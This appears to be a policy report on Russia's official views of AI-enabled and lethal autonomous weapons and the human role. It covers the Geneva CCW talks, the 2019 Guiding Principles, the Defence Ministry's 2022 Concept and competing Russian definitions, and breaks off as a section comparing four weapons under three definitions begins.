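# Russian official views on weapons with artificial intelligence and the human role

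## Who speaks for the Russian military on AI weapons

Russia has set out its position on weapons with artificial intelligence (AI) in a concept the Ministry of Defence adopted in 2022, papers to the United Nations, remarks by ministers and generals, and officers' articles in military journals. The position is fairly stable. Gerald Mako's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), a commentary from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, reduces it to two propositions, that people must remain accountable for lethal force and that each state decides for itself how to ensure this. Russia adds that existing law is enough. In Ukraine, its forces already use drones whose software does part of the navigation and target recognition.

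The texts differ greatly in authority. An order of the Defence Ministry binds the officers under it, unlike a colonel's journal article, but the two can look much alike in English translation. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of the institutions and of the vocabulary of the UN talks, which Russian officials use even where they dispute it.

### The talks in Geneva

Most of that vocabulary comes from meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. In 2014 its parties began to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), roughly, weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the work since 2017. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's *The group of governmental experts on lethal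 autonomous weapon systems*, the group is open to all parties to the treaty, as well as observer states, international organisations and campaign groups.

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) still has no agreed definition of LAWS. The closest it has is a working formula in its draft *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, which covers a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The delegations attached the usual reservation that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. Russia has its own, narrower definition.

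The CCW makes every decision by consensus. The treaty has 128 parties, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and any one of them can block an agreement. In November 2026 a clear majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. Russia refused the word "negotiate", according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, and the parties settled for a promise to "elaborate" an instrument. Because of the consensus rule, a text that the GGE adopts goes only as far as its least willing member would accept. Since Russia could have blocked any such text, its failure to object is some evidence that it found the text acceptable.

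### International humanitarian law and the weapons review

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants, to refrain from attacks that would harm civilians excessively relative to the military gain, and to take precautions before attacking. States in the GGE agree that IHL applies to LAWS. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that the states disagree on whether IHL is clear enough about these weapons or a new framework is needed.

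Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions comes up constantly. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. If an army wanted a drone with software that picks out vehicles, its lawyers would have to ask whether the software can tell a tank from a bus in the weather and terrain where the army means to fly it, and what limits on use would follow if it cannot.

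The article does not prescribe a method for the review or require states to publish the result. Russia stressed both points in its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, and said it would accept a voluntary exchange of good practice within the limits of national security and trade secrets. A review can therefore be thorough or perfunctory, and outsiders cannot be sure which. Austria objected in the GGE in 2019 that national reviews do nothing to build a common standard. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of scientists, also said that functions based on machine learning are technically hard to review at all.

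### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and diplomats often sort weapons by the human's role in the loop, the cycle of detecting, deciding and attacking. A person in the loop approves each attack. For example, the pilot of a small drone watches the camera picture, picks a truck and steers the drone into it.

A person on the loop supervises the weapon and can stop it. The standard example is a warship's close-range gun, which in automatic mode detects an incoming missile and opens fire within seconds while a sailor watches the console. When humans are out of the loop, nobody takes part after launch. For example, an anti-radar loitering munition, something between a drone and a missile, circles over an area until it picks up a radar signal and then dives on the source.

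The labels describe how a weapon is used as much as the weapon itself. The ship's crew can switch the same gun to fire only on command. Even with the loitering munition, a person chose the area, the hour and the type of signal. The real disagreement is over how much that earlier decision counts. According to Mako's summary for the Lieber Institute, Russia holds that commanders can keep oversight through mission planning and the power to abort, without being in the loop for every engagement.

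### The Guiding Principles of 2019

Russia and its critics both accept only one substantial text on LAWS, a list of 11 Guiding Principles. The GGE drew up ten "possible" principles in 2018. In 2019 it dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh, on the interaction of humans and machines. The CCW parties adopted the list that November and annexed it to the UN's *Final report* (2019) of their meeting. The principles below keep their original letters.

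- (a) IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, LAWS included.
- (b) Humans keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, over the whole life cycle, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.
- (c) Human–machine interaction may take various forms, at various stages of a weapon's life, and should ensure that use complies with the law. Its quality and extent depend on the operational context and on the weapon.
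- (d) States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using such weapons, including through a responsible chain of human command and control.
- (e) States must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, which is the Article 36 duty in other words.
- (f) Developers and buyers should consider physical security, protection against hacking, and the risk that terrorists acquire the weapon or that it spreads.
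- (g) Risk assessment and mitigation belong in design, development, testing and deployment.
- (h) States should consider how the technology could help them comply with IHL.
- (i) Policy-makers should not attribute human qualities to the technology.
- (j) Measures under the CCW should not hamper peaceful uses.
- (k) The CCW offers an appropriate framework for the subject.

The list of 11 principles is a political text, which the parties affirmed "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, the GGE dropped "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report at the insistence of the United States. Principle (c) sets no minimum for human involvement in an attack. A government can therefore accept all 11 principles and still hold that an officer meets them by planning the mission and giving the order. Russia told the UN Secretary-General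 in 2025 that its legislation "fully provides" for the principles, but named no statute.

### Who writes what

The Main Directorate of Innovative Development is responsible for AI weapons within the Defence Ministry. Its head, Alexander Osadchuk, announced on 17 August 2022 at the Army-2022 arms show near Moscow that the ministry had created a department for AI technologies to intensify work on their use in weapons. Mikhail Osyko of the Military-Industrial Commission had promised such a department, with its own budget, in May 2021, according to C4ISRNET's *Russian military to develop weapons using artificial intelligence* (2022).

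Its chief, Vasily Yelistratov, told the state news agency TASS that reports from the front were helping to make weapons "more efficient and smarter" (*Russia uses Ukraine combat experience to improve weapon systems*, 2022). Defense News (2024) still described him as the official who oversees AI at the ministry. Both times he talked about equipment and did not address the rules for its use.

The General Staff, which plans operations, has a Military Scientific Committee that steers research in the armed forces and studies what future wars may look like. The committee works on how to fight with new weapons, while the innovation directorate works on getting them built.

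The Foreign Ministry speaks for Russia at the UN. Its diplomats present papers in the name of the Russian Federation and act on instructions. Løvold writes that during the November 2026 conference, the head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. This is hearsay, and Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns on the issue, but the account matches how delegations normally work.

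Andrey Belousov, a Russian ambassador in Geneva who wrote to the GGE's chair in July 2022, is not the Andrei Belousov who became defence minister in 2024. Zysk (2023) cites the ambassador's letter several times in *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*.

Finally, officers publish their own views under their own names, mainly in *Voennaya Mysl* ("Military Thought"), the ministry's journal of military theory. Rank does not indicate how official an article is. Zysk cites one on future conflicts that a lieutenant general, a major general and a colonel signed. Other journals publish similar work. In *Iskusstvennyi intellekt* ("Artificial Intelligence"), an article in the journal *Armament and Economics*, Buravlev and Vetoshkin (2024) argue that AI cannot replace human intellect because human intellect has a moral side as well as a cognitive one. This is close to the official line, but it is the two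 authors' own opinion.

### How much each kind of text can prove

Documents that the ministry has adopted carry the most authority, and the 2022 Concept is the leading example. It sets out what the ministry has told its own people to do, but evidence of whether they do it has to come from the battlefield.

The next kind of source is a submission by the state. It commits the government in front of other governments, so it is the best guide to what Russia will accept or refuse in negotiations. It is much weaker evidence of military practice, because the state writes it to persuade.

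These papers repeat one another. The submissions of 2024, 2025 and 2026 list the same eight means of human control in the same order. This repetition is good evidence that the position is settled, but the three papers are not independent confirmations of it. The English versions are also headed "unofficial translation". In 2024 Russia credited highly automated weapons with adequate "discrimination", and in 2025, in an otherwise almost identical sentence, with adequate "selectivity". Both words probably translate the same Russian word, so an argument that depends on a single English term is weak.

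A remark by a minister or general ranks lower. Its value depends on the occasion and on the speaker's office, since a minister can make policy and a department head mostly describes it. At the Army-2024 forum, Yelistratov said that equipment returning from Ukraine for repair was receiving automatic target tracking, among other things. It is reasonable to conclude that the ministry was fitting such software, but he did not say in that remark who must approve a shot.

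Signed journal articles carry the least official authority. An article is evidence that an idea circulates among officers and that the editors thought it fit to print. Puranen and Kukkola, who studied Russian military journals from 2014 to 2024, warn in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (2025) that the debates in these journals do not entirely match how the ministry and the forces prepare for war. Before 2022, some journal authors expected information superiority to decide future wars, while the armed forces kept developing weapons for limited high-technology wars and nuclear deterrence.

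An officer's argument for more autonomy does not prove that the ministry has ordered it. On some subjects, though, there are few sources other than what officers write. The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) relies mainly on military journals for its account of AI in early warning and the command of nuclear forces.

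This ranking excludes Russia's civilian AI documents. Russia has had a national AI strategy since 2019 and a code of AI ethics since 2021. As Zysk points out, the code consists of recommendations for the civilian sector only, so it is not a rule for the army.

Much of what governs the army is not public. In its 2025 submission the Russian Federation referred to "federal and departmental legal instruments" and to administrative documents and training programmes that deal with IHL and new weapons. The only military document on AI that it named was the 2022 Concept. Zysk notes that many of the strategic papers remain classified, and *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from CSIS, a research institute in Washington, mentions limited visibility since Russia moved to a war economy. Russian officers may therefore have rules that have not been published, and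 outsiders mostly cannot check a diplomat's assurance that a rule exists.

### The main texts, 2018–2026

Russia submitted its early papers to the GGE, including one on definitions (Russian Federation, 2018) and one for the group's report to a review conference (Russian Federation, 2021). From 2024 it also answered the UN Secretary-General's requests for national views, although it considers the GGE the best forum, a position it repeated to a meeting of the CCW parties (Russian Federation, 2024). The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will lists a Russian working paper for March 2024 in its archive *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, but none in *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The latest Russian text is a paper for consultations under a General Assembly resolution (Russian Federation, 2026).

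Titles in quotation marks are the documents' own, and one is translated from Russian. Three dots mark a shortened title, and brackets give its subject. The other entries are descriptions.

| Date | Text | Issued by | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | "Russia's approaches to the elaboration of a working definition…" (LAWS) | Russian Federation | GGE |
| 2019 | "Potential opportunities and limitations of the military use of lethal autonomous weapons systems" | Russian Federation | GGE |
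| 2021 | Considerations for the GGE's final report | Russian Federation | GGE |
| 2022 | "Concept of Activities of the Armed Forces…" (developing and using weapons with AI; the 2022 Concept) | Ministry of Defence | Armed forces; submitted to the GGE in March 2023 |
| July 2022 | Letter from Ambassador Belousov to the chair | Russian mission in Geneva | GGE |
| March 2024 | "Approaches of the Russian Federation to the issue of emerging technologies…" (LAWS) | Russian Federation | GGE |
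| 2024 | Submission on LAWS under resolution 78/241 | Russian Federation | UN Secretary-General |
| 2024 | Working paper on CCW matters, LAWS among them | Russian Federation | Meeting of CCW parties |
| 2025 | Submission on military AI under resolution 79/239 | Russian Federation | UN Secretary-General |
| October 2025 | Statement on LAWS | Russian delegation | UN General Assembly, First Committee |
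| June 2026 | "Position of the Russian Federation on the Prospects of Addressing the Issue…" (military AI) | Russian Federation | UN consultations under resolution 80/58 |

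## The 2022 concept of the Russian armed forces

The full title of the 2022 Concept begins "Concept of Activities of the Armed Forces" and specifies the development and use of weapons systems "with Artificial Intelligence Technologies". Russia submitted it to the GGE as working paper CCW/GGE.1/2023/WP.5. Lumiste (2024) dates the working paper to 7 March 2023 in *There and Back Again?*, a study of Russia and the law of cyberspace.

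Researchers cite the Concept more often than they describe it. Puranen and Kukkola record its adoption in one sentence, and Mako's commentary for the Lieber Institute describes its substance in one. The account below relies on second-hand descriptions like these, not on the text of WP.5, so it cannot quote the Concept or cover it part by part.

### Where the Concept came from

The Concept followed several years of political pressure to put AI into weapons. According to Puranen and Kukkola, Russia at first treated AI as a scientific and economic matter, but in 2020 President Vladimir Putin called it a military priority, needed to counter American and NATO advantages. In 2021 the government made AI a priority in the state arms programme. Puranen and Kukkola present the Concept as a result of these decisions, though they cite no document showing the ministry's motives.

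The ministry had also been expanding its AI research, as Oleg Shakirov described in a 2023 European Leadership Network study of Russian thinking on AI and nuclear command. According to a summary of the study on the study-notes site Knowt, the ministry held its first AI conference in 2018 and opened a military technology park, ERA, with AI among its eight priority research areas. In 2021 it made its 46th Central Research Institute the lead organisation for military AI. The ministry's AI department and the Concept both date from 2022.

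On this account, the Concept grew out of a drive to bring more AI into the armed forces, which is a reason not to assume that the ministry wrote it mainly to restrain the use of AI weapons. Its guidance on human responsibility may still be sincere, since an army that buys such weapons needs some rules for them.

### Whether the UN paper is the whole text

According to the same summary of Shakirov's study, then defence minister Sergei Shoigu approved a "non-public" concept with this title. The description "non-public" is puzzling because the study appeared in November 2023, eight months after the date on WP.5.

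The ministry may be keeping the full text closed and have given the UN a shortened or edited version. It is also possible that the ministry never published the Concept in Russia and that WP.5 is a complete translation. Puranen and Kukkola write that China, unlike Russia, has published no strategic document devoted to military AI, which implies that they regard some Russian document of this kind as public. But they rely on Shakirov for the Concept itself, so they do not settle the question independently.

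How much anyone can infer from WP.5 depends on whether it is the complete concept or an extract. If it is an extract, a rule missing from it may still exist in the closed text. For example, if WP.5 did not name the officer who must approve a new type of armed drone, that omission would be good evidence about Russian practice only if the paper were complete.

### What the available accounts establish

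Mako writes for the Lieber Institute that the Concept "sets out internal guidelines for human accountability in AI-enabled platforms". This is the most specific description of its content in any of these accounts. It indicates that the Concept covers people's responsibility as well as technology, and that the ministry wrote it for internal use. The description does not include who is responsible, for what, or what happens to them if they fail.

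The Concept's title covers both development and use, which suggests that it is meant to apply before a weapon reaches the troops as well as afterwards. The title does not show whether the Concept has separate requirements for testing, storage, modification or disposal, and the accounts do not mention any.

The title also refers to weapons "with artificial intelligence technologies" rather than lethal autonomous weapons, the subject of the Geneva talks. The two categories only partly overlap. A drone that uses image recognition to suggest targets, but fires only when its pilot approves, has AI without being autonomous in the GGE's sense. An old naval mine that explodes when a ship passes acts without human intervention but contains no AI. The title does not indicate how Russia draws the boundary between the two categories.

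The accounts do not give the Concept's definitions, list its principles or state its legal basis. Russia's later papers are much more detailed. Mako's list of design safeguards, limits on targets and area, realistic testing, operator training and the ability to switch a weapon off comes from Russia's submissions to the GGE, and he discusses the Concept separately. Measures that Russia described to diplomats in 2024 are not evidence of what the ministry told its officers in 2022, although the Concept may well contain similar ones, since the same government produced both.

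In 2024, the Russian Federation defended each state's freedom to choose its own method of legal review, but this does not mean that the Concept sets out a Russian method.

### What "concept" means in Russian government

In Russian official usage, a concept (*kontseptsiya*) is a policy document that usually sets out the authorities' view of a subject, their aims and the main areas of work. Detailed rules are usually in other documents. A concept's legal weight depends largely on who approved it and what the approving act requires.

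The best-known example is the Concept of the Foreign Policy, which the president approved by Executive Order No. 229 on 31 March 2023, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on the publication of the Concept of the Foreign Policy* (2023). The government can also approve a concept, as it did in order No. 2129-r of 19 August 2020, which approved a concept for regulating AI and robotics until 2024. One clause of the order approves the concept, and a separate clause makes it an instruction to particular bodies by directing federal executive bodies and the space corporation Roscosmos to be guided by it.

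The public accounts of the 2022 Concept do not identify the legal act that approved it. The summary of Shakirov's study names Shoigu as the person who approved it but gives no order number or date. In its 2025 submission, the Russian Federation wrote only that the Concept "was adopted", without saying by whom.

If Shoigu issued an order telling the armed forces to apply the Concept, officers would have to obey it like any other ministerial order. If he merely approved it as a statement of policy, it would guide the people who write regulations, manuals and training courses, and would bind commanders only through those. Mako's word "guidelines" fits a statement of policy somewhat better, but he was not analysing the Concept's legal status, so his choice of word is weak evidence.

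The difference between the two readings might matter little in practice to a junior officer. A lieutenant who launches drones relies on orders, a manual and training, and is unlikely to consult a ministry policy paper. The Concept can affect the launch only if someone has incorporated it into those orders, the manual or the training.

Many weapon designers, by contrast, work for companies and do not take orders from a military commander. The ministry can still control what they build through technical specifications in contracts, standards and acceptance tests. For example, it could refuse to accept any loitering munition without an abort function. It is unclear from accounts of the Concept whether it requires officials to write such conditions into contracts.

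It seems that the Concept is official ministry policy, but that nobody outside the ministry has shown that it can be enforced directly against a commander or a designer.

### What Russia uses it to show

Russia presents the Concept as part of how it implements IHL and the 2019 Guiding Principles nationally. In its 2025 submission, it mentioned the Concept's adoption between an assurance about military training in IHL and an assertion that Russian legislation fully provides for the principles.

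The placement suggests that the Concept supports the assertion, but Russia did not say which principle it implements, or how. The Concept is also a ministry document, not legislation. It could still be good evidence for some of the principles. Principle (d), for instance, calls for a responsible chain of human command and control, and a ministry document that gave named posts specific duties would be some evidence that the chain exists on paper. Principle (e) requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be lawful, but even a well-written policy cannot show that lawyers carried out that assessment for a particular drone.

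Russia was also discussing its implementation of the principles before it had the Concept. Lumiste cites a Russian paper on the subject, which the UN posted in 2020. The Concept therefore added a military document to a case Russia was already making.

The choice of forum is consistent with the same argument. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the states in the GGE had told the group to intensify its work on proposals and to work out possible measures by consensus. UNODA's web page for 2023 lists six working papers, including a joint paper from seven states, among them the United States and Britain, and another from a group of 14 that included Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines. In *Taking on the War-Builders*, a report for Reaching Critical Will, Acheson (2023) described new proposals at the March session, but accused heavily militarised states and some of their allies of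 blocking binding rules.

Russia submitted a document about its own armed forces. This was reasonable if one accepts Russia's view that states should implement existing law themselves and exchange information about how they do it. The document was of limited use to delegations that wanted common rules, because one ministry's internal policy does not bind other states, and the ministry can presumably amend or withdraw it.

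### What followed

The clearest follow-up is a meeting that the ministry's AI department held on 15 June 2023, about three months after the date of WP.5, to discuss a regulatory framework for AI and the training of specialists. The Institute for the Development of the Information Society (2023), a Russian organisation whose board chairman spoke there, reported that representatives of more than thirty organisations attended, from defence companies, the ministry's research and teaching institutions, and military authorities.

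A good part of the discussion was about standards, including national ones for the terminology and classification of systems with AI. The institute's chairman, Yuri Hohlov, spoke about international and national standardisation. He also heads the data subcommittee of Technical Committee 164, the Russian body for AI standards, so the ministry was also drawing on people who work on civilian standards.

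Terminology was still under discussion, so even if the Concept contains definitions, the department evidently saw a need for further work before engineers and officers could use the same terms for the same systems. If a standard put a drone that follows a target chosen by its pilot in one class, and a drone that finds its own target in another, the ministry could require different tests for each. Without agreed classes, each design bureau has to decide for itself what a general instruction to test AI weapons properly requires. The European Leadership Network described a similar problem when presenting Shakirov's study, saying that the lack of a common language on AI complicates discussion within states as well as between them.

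According to the Institute for the Development of the Information Society, participants in the meeting also discussed AI for modelling complex systems and a Russian decision-support system that would help commanders use their forces in armed conflict. Software that advises commanders is not obviously a "weapons system", so the department's regulatory work appears to have been broader than the Concept's title suggests.

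They considered changes to master's and specialist's degrees and to retraining courses for military specialists. Such teaching is one way a policy on accountability could reach the people who design and operate weapons. The institute's account does not indicate how much of the proposed teaching concerned law or responsibility rather than engineering.

The meeting ended with experts' proposals on modelling, training and regulation, but it did not adopt a rule or a standard. The institute did not mention the Concept in its account, so the link between the meeting and the Concept is an inference from the department's remit and the timing. The inference is plausible because a ministry that has just adopted a general policy would normally turn next to terms, standards and courses.

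A year later, Russian officials unveiled a ten-year defence plan with a section on AI, according to Defense News' *Russian defense plan kicks off separate AI development push* (2024). The outlet took the plan as a sign that Moscow was concentrating on fielding autonomous weapons. The plan shows that AI remained a procurement priority, but it is much weaker evidence that the ministry was carrying out its guidelines on accountability, since the ministry could acquire more weapons without doing so.

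### The American directive

The closest US counterpart is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", which the department reissued in January 2023. It requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon twice, unless the weapon is exempt. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. Before fielding, it needs approval from the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment and the vice chairman. Among other things, these officials check the testing, the legal review, and whether commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that the weapon will stay within the time and area that commanders and operators intended, or else stop or ask for further input. The directive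 exempts some systems, such as supervised guns that defend a crewed ship against sudden attack, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. It does not require a person to approve each shot. The Lieber Institute's *Future of Warfare and Law Series* lists "appropriate human judgment" among several competing terms in the GGE, none of which has majority support.

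Neither Russia's 2025 submission nor Mako's commentary mentions a Russian equivalent of this procedure, with named approving officials, a class of weapons that triggers the review and a test that they must pass. Both accounts are brief, so the Concept or a closed order may still contain one. But outsiders can check much less about Russian approvals than about American ones. If the US Army wanted to field a loitering munition that chose its own targets, a member of Congress could read the directive and ask whether the three officials had signed. The public accounts of the Concept do not identify which officials would have to approve a similar Russian weapon.

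## What counts as a weapon with artificial intelligence

Russia told the UN in its 2025 submission that international law has no agreed definition of weapons with AI, and it did not propose one. It has proposed a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and its Defence Ministry has working definitions for uncrewed systems. Russian military theorists disagree about which machines count as AI. Because definitions differ between texts, the same drone can count as an AI weapon in a journal article and as an ordinary automated weapon in a UN paper.

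### From remote control to full autonomy

Russia gave the GGE some of its Defence Ministry's definitions in *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018). The ministry defined an "autonomous weapons system" as uncrewed equipment, other than a munition, that performs military and support tasks autonomously, under an operator's remote control, or by a mix of the two.

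This definition is very broad. A tracked robot with a machine gun counts as autonomous even if a soldier steers it by radio the whole time. It also seems to fit the ministry's definition of a "semi-autonomous" system, robotic equipment that needs an operator's involvement. Elsewhere in the list, an "autonomous" spacecraft can have a crew, as long as it operates without control from the ground. The ministry evidently used "autonomous" to mean independent of several different things.

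Russia's 2019 paper for the talks in Geneva proposed a much narrower definition, which kept the ministry's framework but removed remote control. It defined fully autonomous systems as "unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carry out combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". Russia repeated this definition almost word for word in its 2024 submission. The Russian word translated as "ordnance" is *boepripasy*, which means munitions.

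AI does not appear in the definition, so a machine that followed a rigid program could qualify if it had no operator. Any operator involvement in the mission would rule out even a machine with excellent image recognition.

Russia does not clearly distinguish automation from autonomy in its UN papers. In 2018 it wrote of existing systems with a high degree of "automation/autonomy". Its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) describes the same systems as having a high degree of "autonomy", and in 2024 and 2025 Russia called them "highly automated". The distinction that matters to Russian diplomats is between all of these systems and "fully autonomous" weapons, which they regard as the only proper subject for the GGE.

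The definition is hard to reconcile with what Russia says about controlling such weapons. In its 2024 submission, Russia wrote that the control system of a LAWS should let a human operator intervene, and it listed continuous monitoring by an operator among the ways to reduce risk. But a weapon that an operator monitors continuously hardly works "without any involvement of the operator", as the definition requires. If monitoring counts as involvement, a weapon built as Russia recommends falls outside the definition, and if it does not, some supervised weapons already in service meet that part of it.

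### Five requirements for a definition

Russia's 2025 submission covers weapons systems and military equipment "with AI technologies" and sets five requirements for a working definition:

- (a) It should describe the types of weapons and equipment, and some important aspects of their use.
- (b) It should allow for future development as well as the present understanding of these weapons.
- (c) Scientists, engineers, technicians, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists should all be able to understand it in the same way.
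- (d) Nobody should be able to read it as limiting technological progress or undermining research on peaceful robotics and AI.
- (e) It should not define the weapons "through functions only".

Russia had set nearly the same requirements for LAWS a year earlier and mostly just changed the name of the weapons. This is a little odd, because a definition of LAWS has to specify how much a machine does alone, while a definition of AI weapons also has to specify what AI is. In its 2026 paper, Russia acknowledged that states have yet to harmonise their definitions of "AI".

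The requirements also differ in kind. One is that a definition be clear enough for engineers and lawyers to understand it in the same way. Another concerns the definition's political effects, so even a perfectly clear definition could fail if it might limit technological progress.

Requirement (e) has the largest practical effect. A functional definition classifies weapons by what they do, for example whether they identify a target and give the command to strike it, regardless of how they are built. Russia argued in 2018 that if those two functions were enough, "we would have to include the already available highly automated war systems". It added that machines perform these functions better than people under certain conditions, and that a definition based on the functions would imply that states wanted to take them away from machines.

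This second point is weak, since a state can define a class of weapons without wanting to abolish it. The first is correct. A purely functional definition does cover weapons that navies have used for decades, and anyone who proposes such a definition has to decide what to do about those weapons.

### Burenok on automation and AI

In *Voennaya Mysl* in April 2021, Major General V. M. Burenok complained of a "fashionable tendency" in the Russian press and military writing to call almost any programmed object AI. Burenok, a reserve officer, heads the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences. He used to run the ministry's 46th Central Research Institute, which studies, among other things, how to develop and procure future weapons. *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021) translates much of his argument.

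For Burenok, automation means that a machine carries out algorithms people wrote for a narrow range of tasks. "Intellectualization" begins when a computer can make decisions under significant uncertainty, from mixed and incomplete information, while the situation keeps changing. He describes AI as a computer's ability to make decisions in varied and fast-changing situations, "similar to a person". He also expects an AI system to learn and adapt, and even to reprogram itself when it meets a situation its algorithms don't cover.

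Suppose a gun fires at any object that approaches a ship above a set speed and within a set range of headings. This is automation in Burenok's sense, however fast the gun is, because the gun applies a rule its designers wrote. A system would be AI if it found a half-hidden vehicle in smoke, detected that its usual cues were failing and worked out new ones.

He did not mean that AI has to be general. He thought a military AI built for as wide a range of tasks as a person handles would cost too much and work less well. He also thought algorithms could run weapons more easily than they could command troops. A weapon has a limited job, but combat situations do not repeat themselves, so nobody can write algorithms for every case of command.

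Burenok argued that the distinction matters in practice because if the armed forces mistake complex automation for AI, they may never develop real AI, which is far harder to build.

Colonel of Justice E. A. Glukhov, a military lawyer, discussed the distinction in the same journal in August 2022. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022) includes a translation of his article. He paraphrased Burenok as saying that AI is no longer confined to a rigid algorithm and can act outside it. This wording is loose, since a neural network is also an algorithm. More precisely, the developers have not specified the response to each situation in advance. Glukhov thought this mattered for the law because the operator of an AI robot sets only the final goal, not the steps towards it.

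Glukhov then sorted military robots into those with a rigid program, those that an operator controls and those with AI. He wrongly presented the Western scheme of humans in, on and out of the loop as equivalent. A robot with a rigid program can attack with nobody in the loop, and a robot with AI can wait for a person's approval. The Russian texts often conflate a machine's intelligence with its autonomy.

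### The definition in the national AI strategy

The national AI strategy, which President Putin approved by decree in October 2019, has more legal weight than a journal article. As quoted by Glukhov, it defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can simulate human cognitive functions, "including self-learning and finding solutions without a predetermined algorithm". Its results on specific tasks must be at least comparable to those of human intellectual activity.

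Burenok's definition of AI and the strategy's both include self-learning and the absence of a predetermined algorithm, and both compare AI with the human mind. Buravlev and Vetoshkin dislike that comparison and deny that AI can replace human intellect. Burenok considers the conditions in which a machine decides and whether it adapts to them, while the strategy adds a standard of performance. Under a literal reading of the strategy, software that recognised tanks much worse than a soldier does would not be AI.

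Whether a weapon counts as having AI can depend on how strictly one interprets self-learning. Developers commonly train a recognition program on thousands of pictures and then freeze it before installing it in a drone. Nobody wrote a rule for what a tank looks like, so the program found a solution without a predetermined algorithm, but it learns nothing in flight. It would probably count as AI under the strategy if it performed well enough, while on a strict reading of Burenok it is sophisticated automation.

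Glukhov read the strategy more strictly, arguing that it had written self-learning into Russian law, so that an AI program will in time differ from the one its developers installed. The word "including" does not clearly make self-learning a requirement, since it could equally introduce examples of cognitive functions or conditions that every system must meet. He also pointed out that the strategy mainly concerns civil law. It does not settle what the Defence Ministry means by a weapon with AI.

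### Why Russia says that LAWS do not exist

Iulia Zhdanova, then acting head of the Russian delegation to the arms control talks in Vienna, told a meeting of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) on 26 February 2025 that the "absence of working models for LAWS" was evidence that the subject was still unresolved (Zhdanova, 2025, *Statement by Ms. Iulia Zhdanova*). The English is a translation, and by "working models" she presumably meant working weapons, not theoretical models, because Russia had written in 2018 of the lack of "actually operating LAWS".

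Russia has not set out its whole argument in one place. Pieced together from its papers, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A weapon is a LAWS only if it carries out its mission without any involvement of an operator.
2. No weapon in service meets this condition, however highly automated it is.
3. So LAWS do not yet exist.
4. High automation allows existing weapons to work in changing combat conditions with adequate selectivity and accuracy, and therefore to comply with IHL.
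5. So states should not put existing weapons in a "special" category that needs immediate restrictions or bans.

Most of the argument depends on what "involvement" means. In 2018 Russia wrote that people give a machine its targeting functions through algorithms, and that no autonomous system, however advanced, can perform its functions "without a human behind it". If programming a weapon or ordering its use counts as involvement, then by definition no weapon could ever be a LAWS, whatever the state of technology.

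If instead only human involvement after launch counts, an anti-radar loitering munition meets the condition, and the Russian definition excludes it only because it is a munition. On either reading, the claim that no LAWS exist depends on how Russia drafted the definition.

Glukhov, a Russian military lawyer writing in the ministry's own journal, does not accept the claim. He wrote that modern autonomous weapons can do everything from searching for a target to killing a person without an operator, and that such cases had "already been recorded". His examples were Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya in 2020 and the machine gun that killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh the same year. How far either weapon acted alone is disputed, so the examples do not refute the diplomats.

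Russia's definition is aimed at future weapons, so it exempts everything in service, and it has no cut-off date. Russia wrote in both 2019 and 2025 that "existing" highly automated systems needed no special category, though by 2025 armies had fielded many new drones. If a design bureau were developing a drone that finds its own targets, Russia could say that such weapons do not exist until the drone was ready, then call it an existing highly automated system once troops had it. Russia has not said that it would do this, but its definition would allow it.

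Russia replies that automation makes weapons selective. In 2018 it gave the example of dropping guided rather than unguided bombs on the same target. It also argues that machines reduce accidental strikes on civilians because they avoid errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state.

The bomb example is valid for aiming, but a person has already chosen the target. Choosing a target is a different task, and a drone with precise aim may still hit a bus that it has misidentified as a troop carrier. Russia wrote that "the practice of actual use" shows existing systems to be selective, but it named no system and gave no error rates.

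Even if the reply were right about every weapon in service, it would show only that those weapons are lawful. They could still fall within the definition, because a definition can cover weapons that states permit. Russia has some reason to worry that the label would lead to bans, since many states want new prohibitions. But it could ask for exemptions for particular weapons, which would be easier to defend than a definition that excludes everything its forces already have. Russia also uses the lack of a definition to oppose a treaty, which is a separate issue.

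### Four weapons under three definitions

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) characterises these systems by what they do, which is to identify, select and engage targets without intervention. In December 2025 the group specified that a system is not excluded merely because a person set the parameters of the target. It also left room to exclude certain types of system later.

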